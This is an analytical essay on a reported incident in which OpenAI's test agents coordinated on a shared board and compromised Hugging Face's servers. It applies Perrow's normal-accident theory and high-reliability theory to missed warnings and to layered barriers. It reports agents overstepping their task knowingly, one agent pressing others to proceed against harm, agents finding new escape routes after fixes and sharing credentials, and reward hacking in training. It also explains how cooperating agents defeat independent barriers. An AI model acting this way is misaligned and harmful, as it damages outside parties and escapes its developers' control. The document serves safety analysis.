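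| 7–8 July | Agents set up a new board the day after testing resumed | None |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led OpenAI to the agents | OpenAI stopped the test and told Hugging Face |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to the decision of 27 June. Anyone who had combined the signs from May, June and early July could have predicted that agents would look for another way to communicate. OpenAI's teams were less tightly coupled than its agents, and the company accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. This supports Kroll and colleagues' claim that organizations usually have the information they need before a disaster. The case also resembles Three Mile Island, where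 Babcock & Wilcox did not send its customers a warning about cooling water until after the accident.

Whether there was time to stop the attack depends on where one starts counting. The attack came more than six weeks after the first sighting and two weeks after the on-call decision. The agents then took only three days to get from a new message board to Hugging Face's servers. They posted an average of ten messages a minute, far too many for a person to follow. OpenAI found out eight days after the attack began, from an alert about something else.

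Williams and Yampolskiy's questions about intervention help locate the weakness. OpenAI could have seen the activity in its records of what the agents did and wrote, but nobody was reading the right ones. It could stop the test once it decided to, but it could not undo what the agents had done on another company's servers. OpenAI later ran an automatic reviewer, already used in its products, on some of the records and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. The models were also over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure under the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. The incident is therefore much stronger evidence about testing than about released products.

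High reliability theory explains the failure well. The sighting in late May was the kind of anomaly that Dietterich wanted organizations to report widely, and on 27 June staff who had seen part of the problem had a chance to halt the test but did not. Defenders of Perrow could answer that on-call teams deal with many alerts and that this one stands out only in hindsight. That is a fair defence of the staff on duty in June but a weak one of the decision to resume the tests on 7 July, after the agents had taken control of the shared service.

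These findings are limited because METR's team spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which it described as often unreliable, to study about 1,300 records of agents' runs. The team also concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not check OpenAI's account of the earlier warnings. That account therefore rests on the company's word, but much of it is unflattering, so OpenAI had little reason to invent it.

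### Agents as components and as actors

Perrow's theory concerns valves, pumps and operators trying to keep a plant running safely, whereas the agents pursued aims of their own. METR found that some recognized that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined it anyway. One agent paused after writing in its reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another then posted an instruction to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, a LessWrong forum discussion of METR's findings, mentions an agent that judged the activity malicious and refused to take part.

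*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) distinguishes accidents, in which people or AI systems cause harm without realizing it, from misalignment, in which a system knowingly acts against its developer's intent. By those definitions, the agents' conduct was largely misalignment. The staff's part was closer to an accident, but the definition of an accident also requires reasonable safety practices, and it is doubtful that resuming the tests met that requirement. Williams and Yampolskiy counted 92 AI incidents reported by 2021, and AI could be seen as the malicious party in only two, one in a video game and one involving rival bots that edited Wikipedia. Neither they nor Maas had much reason to consider opponents inside the system.

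An article on AIhub argues against treating agents as actors at all, because "autonomous behaviour" sounds like an explanation but hides the people who chose the objectives, the training and the permissions. The article is right about responsibility. OpenAI set the impossible tasks, trained the agents to persist, gave them a shared service and disabled some safeguards. In at least one training task, an agent was rewarded for copying the answer it was supposed to work out for itself. But tracing the behaviour to these choices does not mean that anyone could have predicted the result. Under Perrow's theory, people can design every part of a system and still fail to foresee what the parts will do together.

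The objection is much stronger for repairs. OpenAI closed the routes it knew of on 5 and 6 July, and by 8 July the agents had found new ones. A relief valve does not look for another way to leak after engineers fix it. The agents' search for new routes also weakens the usual method of adding independent barriers.

Suppose, for illustration, that two barriers separate an agent from the internet, and that each agent tries each barrier once, with a 1 in 100 chance of getting past it. Suppose also that agents that communicate can all use any way through that one of them finds.

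| Who is trying | Chance that somebody gets past both barriers |
|---|---|
| One agent | 0.01 per cent |
| 1,200 agents that cannot communicate | About 11 per cent |
| 1,200 agents that share what they find | Over 99.99 per cent |

If each of the 1,200 agents has a 1% chance of getting past each of two barriers, and they can't communicate, a single agent has to get past both. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9999^1,200, or about 11%. If they can communicate, one agent can get past the first barrier and another the second. About twelve agents would get past each, so the group would almost certainly get past both. OpenAI's technical report recommends several independent controls on the ground that a group of agents would have to get past all of them at the same time. That holds only if one agent's discovery doesn't help the others, and the agents on the board were sharing credentials,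 tools and results.

A barrier between agents may therefore protect more than an extra barrier between the agents and the internet. It might also help to let agents report a task as impossible without losing more than they would by failing, because they would then have less reason to look for a way out. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that appeared impossible, and that 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed on the board were among the 198 that no model had solved.
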